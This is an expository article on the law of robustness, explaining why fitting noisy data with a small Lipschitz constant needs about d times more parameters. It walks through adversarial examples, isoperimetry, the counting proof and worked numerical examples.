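# The law of robustness: why fitting data smoothly takes more parameters, and whether larger models are less brittle

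## Fitting data and fitting it smoothly

The law of robustness is a theorem in machine learning theory about how large a model must be to fit its training data smoothly, meaning that its output changes only slowly as the input changes. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved it in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* for a broad class of models that includes deep neural networks. Under their conditions, fitting the data smoothly multiplies the number of parameters a model needs by roughly the dimension of the data. They offered the result as a partial explanation of why neural networks in practice have far more parameters than fitting the data alone seems to require.

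### Parameters and interpolation

A parametrized model is a formula with adjustable numbers. The formula f(x) = ax + b has two parameters, a and b, and each choice of values for them gives a different straight line. A neural network is a much larger parametrized model, built as a stack of weighted sums with a simple nonlinear step between one sum and the next. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain that the layout of the network fixes a class of functions, each setting of the weights picks out one function in that class, and training is the search for a setting that works.

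The training data consist of n examples, each with an input x_i, which is a list of d numbers, and a label y_i. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so d is 3,072.

Fitting the data exactly means solving n equations, f(x_1) = y_1 through f(x_n) = y_n, for the model's p parameters. School algebra suggests that about n parameters should be enough. Two points determine a line, three determine a parabola, and a polynomial with n coefficients can pass through any n points that have different x values. Neural networks need a similar number. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) constructs a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters that can fit any labels on n inputs. *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck,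 Li and Nagaraj, 2020) cites results that put the minimum at about one neuron for every d examples. Each neuron has about d weights, so the total is again about n.

Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, including those with wrong labels. In their best-known experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 training set with a random class and trained a network of about 1.65 million parameters on the result. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images but only 9.78% on new images, about what guessing would achieve with ten classes. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training images, but it classified between 86% and 89% of new images correctly, depending on the training settings.

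Classical statistics treats a perfect fit as a warning sign, but a network can fit its training data perfectly and still do well on new data, which is called benign interpolation. The n equations fix the function's values only at the n data points. The law of robustness concerns how fast the function changes between those points.

### The Lipschitz constant

The usual measure of that speed is the Lipschitz constant, written L. Take any two inputs x and x′, divide the change in output by the distance between the inputs, and look for the largest value this ratio can reach over all pairs:

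L = sup |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the straight-line distance between x and x′, and "sup" means the largest value of the ratio, or the limit it approaches if it has no largest value. For a curve drawn on paper, L is the steepest slope.

If the data on that sheet of paper include a point at x = 0.50 with label +1 and another at x = 0.51 with label −1, any curve through both must fall by 2 over a distance of 0.01. Its slope must therefore reach at least 200 in magnitude somewhere. If the second point were at x = 1.50 instead, a magnitude of 2 would be enough. A curve can also be steeper than its data require. A high-degree polynomial may swing wildly between the points it passes through, and these swings can't be detected from its values at those points.

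On a line, crowded inputs force a fit to be steep, but in many dimensions there is far more room. Bubeck and colleagues consider inputs drawn at random from the sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, with labels of +1 and −1 assigned by coin flip. When d is large and n is not astronomically larger, the inputs almost certainly all lie at least a distance of 1 from one another, so some function fits all the labels with an L that stays below a fixed number however large n and d become. From here on, "smooth fit" means a fit with L bounded in this way. A model with few parameters may still be unable to express such a function.

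L matters because it limits how fragile a prediction can be. Suppose the model's answer is the sign of f(x), positive for one class and negative for the other, and f(x) = 1 at some input x. If another input x′ is at distance r from x, the output can change by at most Lr, so f(x′) is at least 1 − Lr. This is positive as long as r is smaller than 1/L, so no change to the input smaller than 1/L can flip the answer.

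Suppose the inputs have length 1. If L = 1, the guaranteed radius is 1, so flipping the answer requires changing the input by at least its own length. No function that takes the values +1 and −1 on such inputs can do better, because two points on the sphere are never more than 2 apart. If L = 32, the radius shrinks to 1/32, or about 3% of the input's length. For a grey-scale image of 32 × 32 pixels, that is equivalent to changing each pixel by about 3% of its typical size, which a person would probably not notice. This example uses 32 because it is the square root of the number of pixels, d = 1,024, and Bubeck and colleagues conjectured that the smallest two-layer networks able to fit random data have a Lipschitz constant of order √d.

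Classifiers with more than two classes compute one score per class and choose the highest. The margin, which is the gap between the top score and the runner-up, then replaces the 1 in the argument above. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with a controlled Lipschitz constant, gives the guaranteed radius as the margin divided by the product of √2 and L. It also shows that the margin is a poor measure of robustness without L. Around one CIFAR-10 image, ResNet-56, an ordinary image network, had a large margin of 10.2, but that margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have L = 1 lost its margin slowly on the same image and had a guaranteed radius of about 0.24.

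A function with a large L may still be robust around a particular image, because L describes the worst pair of inputs anywhere and the function may be nearly flat near that image. But *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves that knowing only L and the margin is not enough to guarantee a larger radius.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to change a model's answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For a given image, they chose a wrong class and searched for the smallest alteration that would make the network output that class. They succeeded with every image on every network they studied. Alterations too faint to see made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a range of unrelated pictures "ostrich".

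The direction of the change matters much more than its size. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 left about half of the classifications correct, even though a person could hardly read the digits.

Szegedy and colleagues already connected this to the Lipschitz constant. They computed an upper bound on L for each of AlexNet's eight main layers, and the product of those bounds is roughly 800,000. They pointed out that a small bound would have ruled out adversarial examples, but a bound this large does not prove that they exist.

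*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple reason to expect brittleness when the input dimension d is large. In a weighted sum with d weights of average size m, shifting every input coordinate by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the sum increases the output by ε × m × d. The increase is proportional to d, even though no coordinate moves by more than ε.

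Ordinary image models still have this problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested models with AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks, and nearly all those without special training for robustness fell below 10% accuracy.

Robust accuracy measures resistance to such attacks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation in an allowed set. For CIFAR-10, the usual set allows each colour value to change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Calculating robust accuracy exactly is intractable even for very small networks, so researchers run strong attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. The published figure is therefore an upper bound that a better attack may lower. Brau and colleagues put the best result on CIFAR-10 at about 74%.

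Results of that kind come from adversarial training, in which the model learns from perturbed inputs instead of clean ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed it as two nested steps. The inner step searches within a fixed radius of each training image for the perturbation that most increases the model's error. The outer step adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on those worst cases, and the two steps alternate until training ends.

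Their MNIST network, trained in the ordinary way, fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under a simple one-step attack. After adversarial training, it was 89.3% accurate under the strongest attack they tried. On the harder CIFAR-10 images, adversarial training gave 45.8% accuracy under the strongest attack. The method has no guarantee because its inner search is only approximate.

Mądry and colleagues also used a picture to illustrate why a robust model may need to be larger. A straight line may separate two groups of points, but if each point is surrounded by a small square representing its allowed perturbations, the line cuts through some of the squares. A boundary that avoids all the squares has to bend around them, and a more complicated boundary needs a more flexible model.

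### Noise in the labels

One more ingredient is necessary before the cost of a smooth fit can be a sensible question. If the labels followed a simple and gentle rule without exception, a small model could learn the rule, fit every example and be smooth as well. Bubeck and Sellke therefore assume that the labels contain some noise, meaning that the input does not completely determine the label. Annotators make mistakes, for one thing, and some images are ambiguous. They measure the noise level as

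σ² = E[Var(y | x)]

In words, hold the input fixed, take the variance of the label that remains, and average this over all inputs.

Suppose the correct label of an input is +1, but one time in ten the recorded label is −1. The average label is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. If the same holds for every input, with the signs reversed where the correct label is −1, the noise level σ² is 0.36. If half the inputs had labels that were always correct and the other half had labels decided by coin flip, the variances would be 0 and 1, and σ² would be their average, 0.5.

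The noise level is also the average squared error of the best possible prediction. If ten examples should all be labelled +1 but one is recorded as −1, a model that outputs 0.8 for all ten is off by 0.2 on nine and 1.8 on the mislabelled one, so its mean squared error is (9 × 0.04 + 3.24) / 10 = 0.36. This model has learned all there is to learn about these inputs. To reduce its training error much further, it would have to output a lower value for the mislabelled example than for the others.

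With a large training set, chance has little effect on the training error. For 60,000 examples with this kind of noise, the training error of the best predictor would typically be within about 0.004 of 0.36. So a training error of 0.30 means that the model has fitted part of the noise, and interpolation, with a training error of zero, means that it has fitted all of it. "Below the noise level" covers any training error from somewhat under σ² down to zero. Networks reach this range easily. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted a varying share of the CIFAR-10 labels, their networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption.

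Noise makes it hard to fit data smoothly. A model that reproduces the wrong labels along with the right ones has to depart from the underlying rule at thousands of unpredictable places without becoming steep at any of them. How many parameters does that take, compared with the roughly n that are enough when steepness doesn't matter? Barely visible changes to an input can still make current models give wrong answers. Is that because the models have too few parameters for a smooth fit?

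## The law of robustness and the trade between size and smoothness

In 2020, Bubeck and colleagues conjectured an answer for networks with two layers and data with completely random labels. A two-layer network with k neurons computes

f(x) = a_1 ψ(w_1 · x + b_1) + … + a_k ψ(w_k · x + b_k)

where ψ is the activation, the nonlinear step that each neuron applies to its weighted sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The inputs are random points on the unit sphere, as before, or Gaussian vectors of length about 1, and the labels are coin flips. Bubeck and colleagues call such data generic. They conjectured that, with high probability over the draw of the data, every network of this form that fits all n examples satisfies

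L ≥ c √(n/k)

where c is a positive constant that does not depend on n, d or k. The weights may be as large as one likes, and ψ may be any function with a bounded slope.

At the minimum of about n/d neurons, the formula gives the L of order √d mentioned earlier. A smooth fit needs k of order n, or about one neuron per example, which raises the parameter count from about n to about nd. Giving every example its own neuron is the most obvious way to fit data smoothly, and it roughly amounts to storing the training set. If the conjecture is right, no other arrangement can fit the data smoothly with substantially fewer neurons.

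Part of the reason is that the output depends on x only through the k sums w · x, so only the projection of x onto k directions matters. Two random points on the sphere are about 1.4 apart, but their projections are typically closer by a factor of √(k/d). With d = 1,000 and k = 10, the projections are about 0.14 apart. If the two points have opposite labels, the output has to change by 2 over that distance, which requires a slope of about 14. Training can choose the k directions to suit the data, but with at least d examples, no choice keeps pairs with opposite labels much farther apart than this on average. Bubeck and colleagues used this argument to prove that L ≥ c√(d/k). This matches the conjecture when n is about as large as d, but the bound does not grow with n, and it becomes trivial once k reaches d.

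For larger n, they proved the conjecture only in special cases, such as polynomial activations at the smallest possible size. They also proved the √(n/k) bound with L replaced by the length of the vector of output weights times the largest factor by which the matrix of input weights can stretch a vector. For the ReLU, this product is only an upper bound on L. In *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, Shmalo (2026) proved the conjecture for the ReLU and similar activations up to one logarithmic factor.

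### Testing the conjecture on trained networks

Bubeck and colleagues also fitted random labels with two-layer ReLU networks of many sizes. They drew Gaussian inputs of typical length 1 and trained on squared error with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent. They used batch normalization, which rescales the weighted sums entering each neuron. They kept a network only if its outputs matched every label when rounded to +1 or −1 and had a small squared error before rounding. L is hard to compute, so they drew 1,000 fresh random inputs for each network, measured the length of the gradient at each input, which is the slope there in the steepest direction, and recorded the largest value.

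One experiment fixed n at 10,000, varied d from 10 to 5,000, and compared networks with k = n neurons against networks with k = 10n/d, which shrank from 10,000 neurons to 20 as d grew. With k = n, the largest gradient stayed roughly constant. With k = 10n/d, it rose roughly linearly with √d, as the conjecture predicts. Another experiment varied n from 100 to 2,000, d from about 50 to about n, and k from about 10 to about n. Its 906 results showed a linear trend against √(n/k).

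This evidence is suggestive but indirect. A maximum over 1,000 random points never overestimates L, but it may underestimate it if the steepest places are rare. The conjecture is also about the smoothest network of a given size, which training may not find.

In a smaller check, Shmalo tried to get closer to the smoothest network by penalizing an upper bound on L during training. The networks fitted labels on 192 random points in 24 dimensions to well below the noise level. As the number of neurons rose from 24 to 384, √(n/k) fell from 2.83 to 0.71, but the largest measured gradient fell only from 5.52 to 4.75. All the networks were steeper than √(n/k), as expected. Shmalo notes that the penalty is only a stand-in for L and that the optimization stopped short of the true minimum, so smoother networks of these sizes may well exist.

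### The theorem of 2021

Bubeck and Sellke restated the law using the number of parameters, p, instead of the number of neurons, k. A two-layer network has p ≈ kd parameters, so n/k is about nd/p, and this form makes sense for any parametrized model, however many layers it has. They also extended the law from coin-flip labels to any labels that contain some noise, and from exact interpolation to any fit whose training error is below the noise level. Their paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at NeurIPS 2021.

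Informally, the theorem is that a model whose mean squared training error is at most σ² − ε has, up to logarithmic factors,

L ≥ (ε/σ) √(nd/p)

With high probability over the draw of the training data, the bound holds for all functions in the model class at once. A better training method or a longer search therefore can't get below it without more parameters.

The factor ε/σ measures how much of the noise the model has fitted, where ε is how far the training error falls below σ². A model that interpolates exactly has ε = σ², so the factor is σ. For coin-flip labels, σ = 1 and the factor is 1. In the earlier example with one wrong label in ten, σ² is 0.36, so the factor for an interpolating model is 0.6. A model that stops at a training error of 0.30 has ε = 0.06 and a factor of 0.1. The lower bound on L is then six times smaller, and the number of parameters needed for a given L is 36 times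 smaller, because the bound is inversely proportional to √p.

The exact statement has a few more symbols. It assumes n independent examples with labels between −1 and 1, and a noise level σ² above zero. It also assumes the following:

- The model has p real parameters. The distance between any two allowed parameter settings is at most W, and moving the parameters by a distance s changes the output by at most Js at any input.
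- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that every slowly changing function is nearly constant on most of the data. A constant κ measures how nearly, with smaller values meaning tighter concentration. The data may also be a mixture of several such distributions.
- There are enough examples. For a single distribution, nε² has to be at least 10,000 × log(8/δ), where δ is the allowed probability that the statement fails.
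- The dimension d is at least a constant times κL²σ²/ε². Without this condition, the bound still holds with ε in place of ε/σ.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class with a training error of at most σ² − ε satisfies

L ≥ ε / (σ√(Cκ)) × √( nd / (p log(1 + 60WJ/ε) + log(4/δ)) )

where C is a fixed number. The phrase "up to logarithmic factors" refers mainly to the logarithm that multiplies p. It grows very slowly with W and J. If WJ is a trillion and ε is 1, the logarithm is about 32, which lowers the bound on L by a factor of √32, or a little under 6.

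The theorem also assumes a scale for the inputs. The standard examples of isoperimetry with κ of about 1 are the sphere of radius 1 and a Gaussian whose coordinates each have variance 1/d, so a typical input has length about 1. Rescaling the same data so that coordinates have typical size 1 makes every input and distance √d times longer and every slope √d times smaller, so the bound becomes √(n/p) instead of √(nd/p). The model is no more robust, because an attacker's change also becomes √d times longer. Interpreting a value of L therefore requires knowing the typical distance between inputs.

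### A worked example

Take n = 10,000 examples in d = 1,000 dimensions, with coin-flip labels and an exact fit, so that ε/σ = 1. Then nd is 10 million. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the law gives these values:

| Parameters p | Parameters per example | L at least about | 1/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 32 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

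The last column gives the largest guaranteed radius that such an L allows. Ten times as many parameters lower the bound on L by a factor of 3.2, and four times as many halve it. Past 10 million parameters, the formula gives a bound below 1, which is uninformative because any function that fits both labels on the sphere has an L of at least 1.

Ignoring the constants makes a large difference here. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves the theorem again with every constant written out, and its bound includes a factor of 1/512. This factor reduces the 32 in the first row of the table to 0.06, far below the 1 that any fit must have. Even with the logarithm left out, the explicit bound for one parameter per example exceeds 1 only when d is above roughly 262,000. The example also has too few data points. Bubeck and Sellke's condition on nε² requires more than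 20,000 examples even in the most favourable case, and Peter's version requires more than 11,000.

Peter did not try to optimize the constants, so the true ones may be much better. The table still illustrates how the bound scales with n, d and p, but the theorem does not prove the table's values for a model of that size. Using √(nd/p) to predict how many parameters a real system needs assumes that the hidden constants are close to 1.

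### Functions that reach the bound

For generic data, simple constructions come close to the lower bound because random points in many dimensions are widely spaced. In the worked example, even the closest of the 50 million pairs of inputs are about 1.27 apart, which leaves plenty of room to fit each example separately.

Bubeck and colleagues do this with one ReLU neuron per example:

f(x) = Σ 10 y_i ReLU(x_i · x − 0.9)

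On the sphere, the product x_i · x equals 1 at the example x_i and drops below 0.9 once x is more than about 0.45 away. The neuron for x_i is therefore zero except in a small cap around that example. At the centre of the cap its value is 10 × (1 − 0.9) × y_i, which equals the label y_i. The caps do not overlap, and the slope inside each is at most 10, so L is at most 10 however large n and d become. The network has n neurons and about nd parameters. Shmalo gives a variant with 2n neurons and an L below 5.

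Bubeck and Sellke place a smooth bump around each example. Its height equals the label at the centre and falls to zero within a distance of 1. Specifying the function takes the d coordinates and the label of every example, or n(d + 1) numbers. In the worked example, a bounded L takes 10,010,000 parameters with this construction, which agrees with the last row of the table up to constants.

Projecting every input onto a fixed subspace of p/n dimensions makes smaller models possible. Each bump's centre then has only p/n coordinates, so n bumps take about p parameters. The projection also brings the inputs closer together, multiplying distances by about √(p/(nd)). The bumps have to become narrower by the same factor, so their slopes grow to the order of √(nd/p), which is the law's lower bound. With a million parameters in the worked example, the projection keeps 100 of the 1,000 dimensions,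 so distances shrink to about a third and the bumps become about three times as steep as in the full space.

The projection can't go all the way down to p = n, because that would squeeze 10,000 points onto a line, where many of them would almost coincide. At least on the order of log n dimensions must remain. Networks near the smallest sizes need other constructions. If n is smaller than d by a constant factor, a single linear function w · x can fit any labels, and Bubeck and colleagues show that the shortest suitable w has length at most √(2n). One neuron is then enough, and √(2n) matches √(n/k) at k = 1 up to a constant factor.

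For larger n, the construction is the sum Σ y_i (x_i · x)^q, with q an even number. At any training input, that input's own term equals its label, while the other terms are tiny and have random signs, so they largely cancel. An algebraic identity reduces the number of neurons needed to compute the sum from n to about d^(q−1). When n is just below d^q, that count is close to n/d, the fewest neurons that can fit the data, and L is of order √(n/k) as conjectured. The fit is only approximate, and the construction works only when n is close to an even power of d.

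Between these extremes, the trade-off for two-layer networks is not fully known. Bubeck and colleagues found a construction in which n/k examples with the same label share a neuron, but its L is of order n/k, times a logarithm, while the conjecture has √(n/k). With 100 examples per neuron, these rates are 100 and 10, ignoring constants and the logarithm. The projected bumps achieve the better rate, and the trade-off curve is known to be right for parametrized functions in general, up to constants and logarithms. But the projected bumps are not two-layer networks, and according to Shmalo it remains open whether two-layer networks much narrower than n can match their rate. The lower bound may therefore be too low for two-layer networks of intermediate width.

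The claim that a smooth fit needs d times as many parameters as a mere fit also depends on how many parameters a mere fit needs. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) cites results showing that ReLU networks can memorize any n distinct examples with only about √n parameters, up to logarithmic factors. For n = 10,000, that would be around 100 parameters. But Peter proves that a fit below the noise level is almost impossible unless p × log(48WJ/ε) is at least of order nε². For a network with only √n parameters, the logarithm must therefore be of order √n, so WJ must grow exponentially in √n. Each parameter then needs a very large number of digits, because a tiny change in it can completely change the output. A mere fit to noisy labels therefore still needs on the order of n digits in total.

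*The Cost of Robustness* also considers a weaker condition than a small L everywhere, in which the answer only has to stay the same within a ball around each training example. It measures the ball's radius as a fraction of the distance between examples with different labels. When that fraction is small, a robust fit needs the same order of magnitude of parameters as an ordinary one, and the requirement grows as the fraction increases. This is compatible with the law of robustness, which allows a radius of about 0.03 in the worked example even with one parameter per training example. The full factor of d is needed when the radius is comparable to the distance between the examples.

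## Why a small model cannot fit noisy data smoothly

The proof of the 2021 theorem works by counting. A smooth function chosen before the data is drawn has almost no chance of matching noisy labels, and a model with few parameters offers too few functions for one of them to match the labels by chance. The proof's only assumptions about the inputs are that they are drawn independently and that their distribution satisfies isoperimetry.

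### Isoperimetry

By Bubeck and Sellke's definition, a distribution of inputs in d dimensions satisfies isoperimetry with constant κ if, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

P(|f(x) − m| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt² / (2κL²))

Here x is a random input, m is the average of f over the distribution, and exp(a) means e to the power a. The left side is the share of inputs at which f differs from its average by t or more. The upper bound on that share falls exponentially as d grows, and it is looser for a larger L because a steeper function can vary more.

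The simplest example is the sphere of radius 1 with f(x) = x₁, the first coordinate, for which L = 1. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d and a typical coordinate is about 1/√d in size. On an ordinary sphere (d = 3), half of the surface has a first coordinate larger than 0.5 in magnitude. In 1,000 dimensions, a typical coordinate is about 0.03 in size, and by the formula with κ = 1, at most about 4 points in a billion have a first coordinate larger than 0.2 in magnitude. Nearly the whole surface therefore lies in a thin band around the equator, whichever direction is north.

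A theorem of Paul Lévy extends this from coordinates to all slowly changing functions. Among all regions that cover half of the sphere, a hemisphere gains the least area when widened by a fixed distance. In 1,000 dimensions, a hemisphere widened by 0.2 covers all but a few billionths of the sphere, so any other half widened by 0.2 covers at least as much. Now take a function with Lipschitz constant L and the half of the sphere where it is at or below its median. Almost every point on the sphere lies within 0.2 of that half, so the function almost never exceeds its median by more than 0.2L. The same reasoning applied to the other half shows that the function almost never falls more than 0.2L below its median. The name isoperimetry comes from the classical isoperimetric problem, which asks what shape has the smallest boundary for a given volume.

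### One function against random labels

Suppose first that the labels are coin flips and that a fit has to be exact. Fix a function f with Lipschitz constant L before drawing any data. Its average m can't be near both +1 and −1. Say that m is zero or negative (if it is positive, swap the two labels in what follows). At every example labelled +1, f then has to be at least 1 above its average, and isoperimetry with t = 1 limits the probability of this to 2 exp(−d/(2κL²)). About n/2 examples have the label +1, and the draws are independent, so these probabilities multiply. Leaving out constants in the exponent, the probability that f matches all n labels is at most about

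exp(−nd/L²)

With n = 10,000, d = 1,000 and L = 2, the exponent nd/L² is 2.5 million. If we keep the constants and set κ = 1, the exponent is about 620,000.

For comparison, a function that outputs +1 or −1 with no restriction on its slope matches 10,000 coin flips with probability 2^(−10,000), or about exp(−6,900), because it has even odds of matching each one. A smooth function is close to its average almost everywhere, but to match the flips it has to be far from its average at about half of the examples, and the chance of that at each one is much lower than even.

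Bubeck and Sellke reach the bound with sums of bumps, which are smooth and still fit every label. This argument does not rule them out because whoever builds one sees the data first and puts a bump on each example. The function is zero on nearly all of the sphere, and a fresh sample of inputs would almost certainly miss every bump.

*The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) explains why this step needs some restriction on how the inputs are distributed. For any function with values between −1 and 1, smooth or not, a standard inequality limits the probability of a deviation of t to 2 exp(−t²/2). Isoperimetry improves on this limit whenever L is below √(d/κ), which is about 32 in the example. A bound that used only the diameter of the input space would improve on the standard inequality only for L below 2 divided by the diameter. On the unit sphere, which has diameter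 2, this means L below 1, and a function that flat cannot fit both labels.

### Many functions

Now fix N functions in advance, each with a Lipschitz constant of at most L. The probability that at least one of them fits is at most the sum of their separate probabilities:

N × exp(−nd/L²) = exp(log N − nd/L²)

where log is the natural logarithm. This step, known as a union bound, is valid however much the functions resemble one another. Unless log N is at least about nd/L², a fit is extremely unlikely. In the example, N would have to be around e to the power 2.5 million, a number with more than a million digits. Solving for L gives

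L ≥ √(nd / log N)

Without the smoothness requirement, the same calculation uses the guessing probability 2^(−n) and gives log N ≥ 0.69n. Requiring smoothness therefore raises the necessary log N from about n to about nd/L², which is where the law's factor of d comes from.

### From parameters to a finite list

A model with p real-valued parameters can represent infinitely many functions, so a union bound over all of them is useless. But two nearly equal parameter settings give nearly the same function, so the union bound only needs to cover a finite list of settings, called a net, that comes close to every setting the model allows.

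Moving the parameters by a distance s changes the output by at most Js, so Peter spaces the net at η = ε/(16J), where ε is again the margin below the noise level. Two settings within η of each other then have outputs within ε/16 of each other everywhere. The net contains only settings whose functions have a Lipschitz constant of at most L. These are picked one at a time, each more than η away from all earlier picks, until no more will fit. Every setting that meets the Lipschitz condition is then within η of one in the net.

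The size of the net follows from comparing volumes. Draw a ball of radius η/2 around each setting in the net. These balls don't overlap, and they all lie inside one ball of radius W + η/2, where W is the greatest distance between two allowed settings. In p dimensions, the volume of a ball is proportional to its radius to the power p, so the number of small balls is at most

N ≤ ((W + η/2) / (η/2))^p ≤ (3W/η)^p = (48WJ/ε)^p

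and hence log N ≤ p log(48WJ/ε).

Each extra parameter multiplies the length of the list by a fixed factor, so it adds a fixed amount to log N. If WJ is a trillion and ε is 1, that amount is about 31.5, or 45 binary digits. A model with 10,000 parameters then has log N of at most 315,000, far below the 2.5 million that an exact fit with L = 2 requires in the example, ignoring constants. By this count, such a fit would take about 80,000 parameters. Substituting the bound on log N into L ≥ √(nd / log N) gives the law of robustness, with p still multiplied by a logarithmic factor.

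The list is finite only because the parameters have a bounded range, a condition that Shmalo's proof for two-layer networks does without.

### Fitting part of the noise

Even if a model fits every label exactly, the nearest function in the net fits them only approximately, so the proof has to cover approximate fits. The method that handles them also extends the law to any training error below the noise level and to labels that are only partly random.

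Write g(x) for the average label at input x, which is the best possible prediction, and z_i = y_i − g(x_i) for the noise in the label of example i. At any given input, the noise averages zero, and its mean square over all inputs is σ². Let h = f − g be the difference between the model and the best prediction. The model's error on example i is then f(x_i) − y_i = h(x_i) − z_i. Squaring this and averaging over the n examples gives

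training error = avg(h²) − 2 avg(zh) + avg(z²)

Suppose that the training error is at most σ² − ε. With enough examples, avg(z²) is almost certainly at least σ² − ε/4, and avg(h²) can't be negative. Rearranging,

2 avg(zh) = avg(h²) + avg(z²) − training error ≥ 0 + (σ² − ε/4) − (σ² − ε) = 3ε/4

so avg(zh) is at least 3ε/8. A model can get below the noise level only if its departures from the best prediction line up with the noise. The best predictor itself has h = 0, and its avg(zh) is zero. A model that interpolates has h(x_i) = z_i at every example, so its avg(zh) equals avg(z²), which is about 0.36 in the earlier case of one wrong label in ten.

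This form of the algebra is Peter's. Bubeck and Sellke's version differs slightly but leads to the same place.

Isoperimetry concerns f − m, the departure of f from its own average, so the next step is to split the product:

avg(zh) = avg(z(f − m)) + m avg(z) − avg(zg)

The last two terms are close to zero in a large sample because the noise averages zero at each input. We can also assume that f stays between −1 and 1, and therefore that the average m does too, since cutting off values outside that range can only improve the fit and never makes f steeper. If each of the two terms contributes at most ε/16, avg(z(f − m)) must still be at least ε/4.

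A smooth function f fixed in advance is very unlikely to fit the noise. At a typical input, the size of f − m is at most about L/√d, and multiplying by the noise gives it a random sign. Averaging n such terms reduces the typical size to about L/√(nd), or 0.0006 in the example. To fit coin-flip labels exactly, the average has to be about 1, nearly 1,600 times its typical size. The tails of such averages fall off roughly like those of a bell curve, so the probability of this is around exp(−1,600²/2), or about exp(−1.3 million). The exponent is again nd/L², up to a factor of 2.

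The union bound over the net then works as before. Moving from a model to its nearest neighbour in the net costs at most half of the margin, so the neighbour's training error is at most σ² − ε/2. The algebra still applies with ε/2 in place of ε.

A large N weakens only one part of this argument. Whether avg(z²), avg(z) and avg(zg) are close to their expected values depends only on the data, so their failure probabilities are counted once, however many functions the net contains. The union bound multiplies only the failure probability for avg(z(f − m)) by N. The number of examples the theorem requires therefore depends on ε and the allowed failure probability δ, but not on p.

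The argument so far gives a bound proportional to ε, which Bubeck and Sellke improve to ε/σ, a larger bound when the noise is weak. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of avg(z(f − m)) is at most avg(z²) × avg((f − m)²). Since avg(z²) is almost certainly below 2σ², the function must vary by at least the order of ε/σ over the training inputs to fit the data. Isoperimetry limits the typical square of f − m to the order of κL²/d. The theorem's condition that d be at least a constant times κL²σ²/ε² keeps the typical variation well below the amount needed for the fit.

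### The same result as a limit on memorization

Bubeck and Sellke also restate the law as a generalization bound, meaning a limit on how far a model's error on new data can differ from its training error. The restatement uses a standard measure of how well a class of functions can match pure noise, called Rademacher complexity. Draw n inputs, flip a fair coin for each to get a sign s_i of +1 or −1, and find the function in the class whose outputs agree best with the signs. The complexity is the average result over many repetitions:

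Rad = E[ sup |s_1 f(x_1) + … + s_n f(x_n)| / n ]

where "sup" ranges over all functions f in the class and E is the average over inputs and signs. For functions with values between −1 and 1, a complexity of 1 means that the class can match any pattern of signs, while a complexity near 0 means that all its functions are nearly unrelated to random signs. The experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained a network on random CIFAR-10 labels is close to a direct test of this kind. The network matched them all, so one would expect the complexity of its class to be close to the maximum.

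For a class of N functions whose Lipschitz constants are at most L, the counting argument gives, up to a constant factor,

Rad ≤ max( 1/√n, L√(κ log N / (nd)) )

A class with no smoothness requirement has only the standard bound, which is of order √(log N / n). In the earlier example, with 10,000 parameters and log N = 315,000, the standard bound is about 5.6, which is useless because the complexity never exceeds 1. For the functions in the class with L of at most 2, the bound is about 0.35, ignoring the constant factor. This second bound reaches 1 when log N is 2.5 million, the same threshold as before.

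The complexity matters because it controls the gap between training error and error on new data. In the form that von Berg and colleagues use, for a loss of magnitude at most a, the error on new data exceeds the training error by at most

2 Rad + a√(2 log(2/δ) / n)

for all functions in the class at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here Rad is the complexity of the losses, which for common losses is at most a constant times that of the functions themselves.

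This gives another way to derive the law. No predictor has an expected squared error below σ² on new data. If the gap between training error and expected error is small for every smooth function in the class, then none of those functions can have a training error far below σ². A smooth model with far fewer than nd parameters therefore cannot memorize noise, even if it has many more parameters than examples. This version also applies to losses other than squared error, if the loss changes at a limited rate with the model's output.

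With more than nd parameters, a smooth model may be able to memorize noise, but the bound does not imply that training will produce such a model. Memorizing noise also doesn't have to ruin performance on new data. When it doesn't, the interpolation is called benign.

### The size of the constants

The exponents of 2.5 million and 620,000 came from exact fits to coin flips. The general argument gives a much smaller exponent. In Bubeck and Sellke's explicit bound for a finite class, it is ε²nd/(10,000κL²), which equals 250 in the example when ε = 1 and κ = 1. Each parameter adds 31.5 to log N, so eight parameters raise log N above 250, and the explicit bound would rule out almost no model.

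Peter's explicit version of the law for models with real parameters is

L ≥ (ε/512) × √(nd / (κQ)), with Q = p log(48WJ/ε) + log(16/δ)

For a model of any size, Q is essentially p times the logarithm. As before, the bound is informative only if it exceeds 1, which requires

nd/Q > 262,144 × κ/ε²

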